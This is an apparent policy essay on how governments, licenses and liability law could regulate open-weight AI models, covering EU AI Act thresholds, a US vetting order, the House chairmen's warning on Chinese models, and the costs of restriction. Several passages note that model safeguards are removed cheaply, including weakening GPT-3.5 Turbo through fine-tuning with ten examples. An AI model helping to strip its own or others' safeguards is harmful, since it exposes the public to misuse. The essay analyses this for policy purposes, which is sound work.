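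A new ban on publishing model weights might also conflict with the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. A developer could sue, and a court might suspend the ban until it ruled, which could allow the developer to publish in the meantime.

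### What European law asks of developers and modifiers

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, including those that people can download for free. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model that can generate text, images or video usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. Its developer must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

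Open-source developers don't have to do the first two. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's design, under a license that lets people use, change and share it freely. The Act doesn't require them to release training data or code, so Qwen3.8-27B could qualify even though it isn't open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. But a very capable model can fall below that threshold, as Kimi K2.5 does by Epoch AI's estimate. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, but people may already have downloaded it by then.

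Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too if the change is large enough. Under the Commission's rough test, it is large enough if it used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the modifier can't find out how much computation the original used, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model.

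Almost nobody who removes a model's safeguards comes near this threshold. Removing Llama 2's cost one thirty-thousandth as much as training the model, so if cost is a fair guide to computation, someone could do it 10,000 times before reaching a third of the training computation. Gomes calls this a blind spot, since the most dangerous changes need hardly any computation. A much lower threshold would cover huge numbers of hobbyists, most of whom had done nothing dangerous. A rule based on what a change does, such as removing refusals, would address the danger more directly, but a regulator would still have to find the person responsible.

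If a developer breaks its duties, the European Commission can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. That could end all use of a closed model in Europe, but for an open model it would end only new downloads from the developer and any hubs that cooperated.

### American tests that leave out open models

President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that led to a voluntary system for vetting the most advanced models for cybersecurity risks. Three unnamed people told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*) that the vetting would not cover open-weight models. Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) pointed out that in October the government still hadn't published the framework, so outsiders couldn't be sure which models it covered.

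An exemption made some sense while open models were clearly weaker. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted in early August that open models didn't yet have the abilities of the top American models. GLM-5.3 came out later that month and could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, so a test that leaves out open models now misses some of the models most worth checking.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that reviews of AI models should include open-weight ones. It rejects the idea that developers can skip safeguards because users can remove them, and says a review has force only if a government can ban the models that fail. It quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who objects that an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. Peng is probably right about weights that are already public. But if the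 review came before publication, an American developer would still have the only copies, and a ban could prevent the model's spread. An American ban wouldn't have the same power over a Chinese developer.

Congress has paid more attention to where open models come from. On November 20, the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American companies were coming to depend on Chinese open models, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. Officials could enforce the restrictions fairly easily, because contractors have to answer questions about the software they use. The plan would reduce dependence on China, but a criminal could still download GLM-5.3 and would have more American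 open models to choose from.

### Why use limits in licenses are hard to enforce

A developer could also try to restrict a model through its license. Chae and colleagues found that about 61 percent of the 500 most-downloaded models had permissive licenses, which don't limit how a model is used. About 18 percent had custom licenses that do include such limits, like the ones Meta wrote for Llama.

Even custom terms are difficult to enforce against strangers, because a contract binds only people who agree to it. American courts have been skeptical of terms that sit behind a link when nothing draws the user's attention to them. Copyright can bind people without their agreement, but if courts decide that it doesn't cover weights, someone who gets a model from a friend or a file-sharing network may have no obligations to the developer.

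It is also unclear which later models a license covers. A model distilled from the original's answers may have learned many of its abilities without containing any of its weights, whereas a fine-tuned copy contains most of them. Licenses can also overlap. Users of DeepSeek's distilled models have to follow both the permissive MIT license and the license of the base model that DeepSeek trained further.

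Chae and colleagues propose licenses for open-weight models with the rules on use built in. These would give users proper notice of the rules and remove the conflict with permissive licenses. A developer would still have to catch someone breaking the rules and then find a court with power over that person. Such licenses are most useful against companies, because companies are easier to find and have money to pay damages.

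### Who would be liable for a derivative

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes Qwen3.8-27B to give medical advice and shares the result for free. A company puts it in a paid app, and a patient is injured after taking a dangerous dose the app recommended. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The patient would have to show that the app was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company had been careless.

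The company that sold the app would be the easiest to hold liable. The hobbyist probably wouldn't be liable, because the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Alibaba could argue that the defect came from changes it didn't control. Gomes likewise expects the deployers of modified models to bear most of the product liability, but concedes that this does little about misuse by people who aren't running a business.

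If someone uses a model to commit a crime, they are the obvious person to blame, if the police can find them. The law is much less settled on whether a victim could also sue whoever removed the model's safeguards. A court might ask whether the person who removed them could have foreseen the crime, which would be easier to prove if the model's description advertised it for ransomware than if the model merely answered every question.

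dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* makes a general case for dividing responsibility this way. Carmakers certify their cars, drivers need licenses, and bars can lose theirs, so each rule applies to whoever controls a particular decision. On this approach, governments would rarely block a release. The division works well for medical apps and biased hiring tools. It works badly for a catastrophe, because no hobbyist could pay for the damage and few companies could. A developer that expected a lawsuit might hold back a dangerous model, but one that expected to be bankrupt either way would have less reason to spend money on preventing the worst cases.

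### What opponents say restriction would cost

Opponents of restriction argue that it often fails to control the dangerous ability. In *Model Panic*, the R Street Institute asks whether limiting access to one provider does more than decide who can use an ability easily and who must find another way to get it. The safeguards on closed models can also be weakened. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. OpenAI could, however, change that service for all users.

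Restricting American open models could also push users toward Chinese ones. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, expects this shift to happen worldwide and thinks controls may only buy time. Two days after the American order against Anthropic's models, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The city had presumably started the project before the order, but a foreign government has reason to prefer a model that Washington can't switch off.

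Poorer countries would lose the most. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centers in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors that AI needs. Countries without those processors can download a small open model and run it on ordinary servers. If they couldn't, many would have to send their citizens' data to a foreign company or do without AI. Gomes also expects some demand to move to smugglers and unmonitored services, and mentions an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors.

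Businesses object to the expense of restricting open-weight models. The Business Software Alliance told lawmakers in December that companies in many industries benefit from these models' lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that open models help defensive tools spread, and that preventing misuse should rely more on the companies that provide access to models. These companies can cut off abusive customers, but they can't cut off people who run models at home, and those are the people restrictions are mainly supposed to stop.

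Most of these drawbacks come from broad restrictions. An article in Just Security proposes choosing how to release each model based on its risk, instead of trying to keep public information from certain countries. For instance, a rule that held back only models that failed a test for mass-casualty weapons would not affect Rio's chatbot or nearly all business uses. The rule would still need China's cooperation. If Moonshot or Z.ai could publish a model that an American developer had to withhold, the American rule would mostly affect whose model people downloaded.
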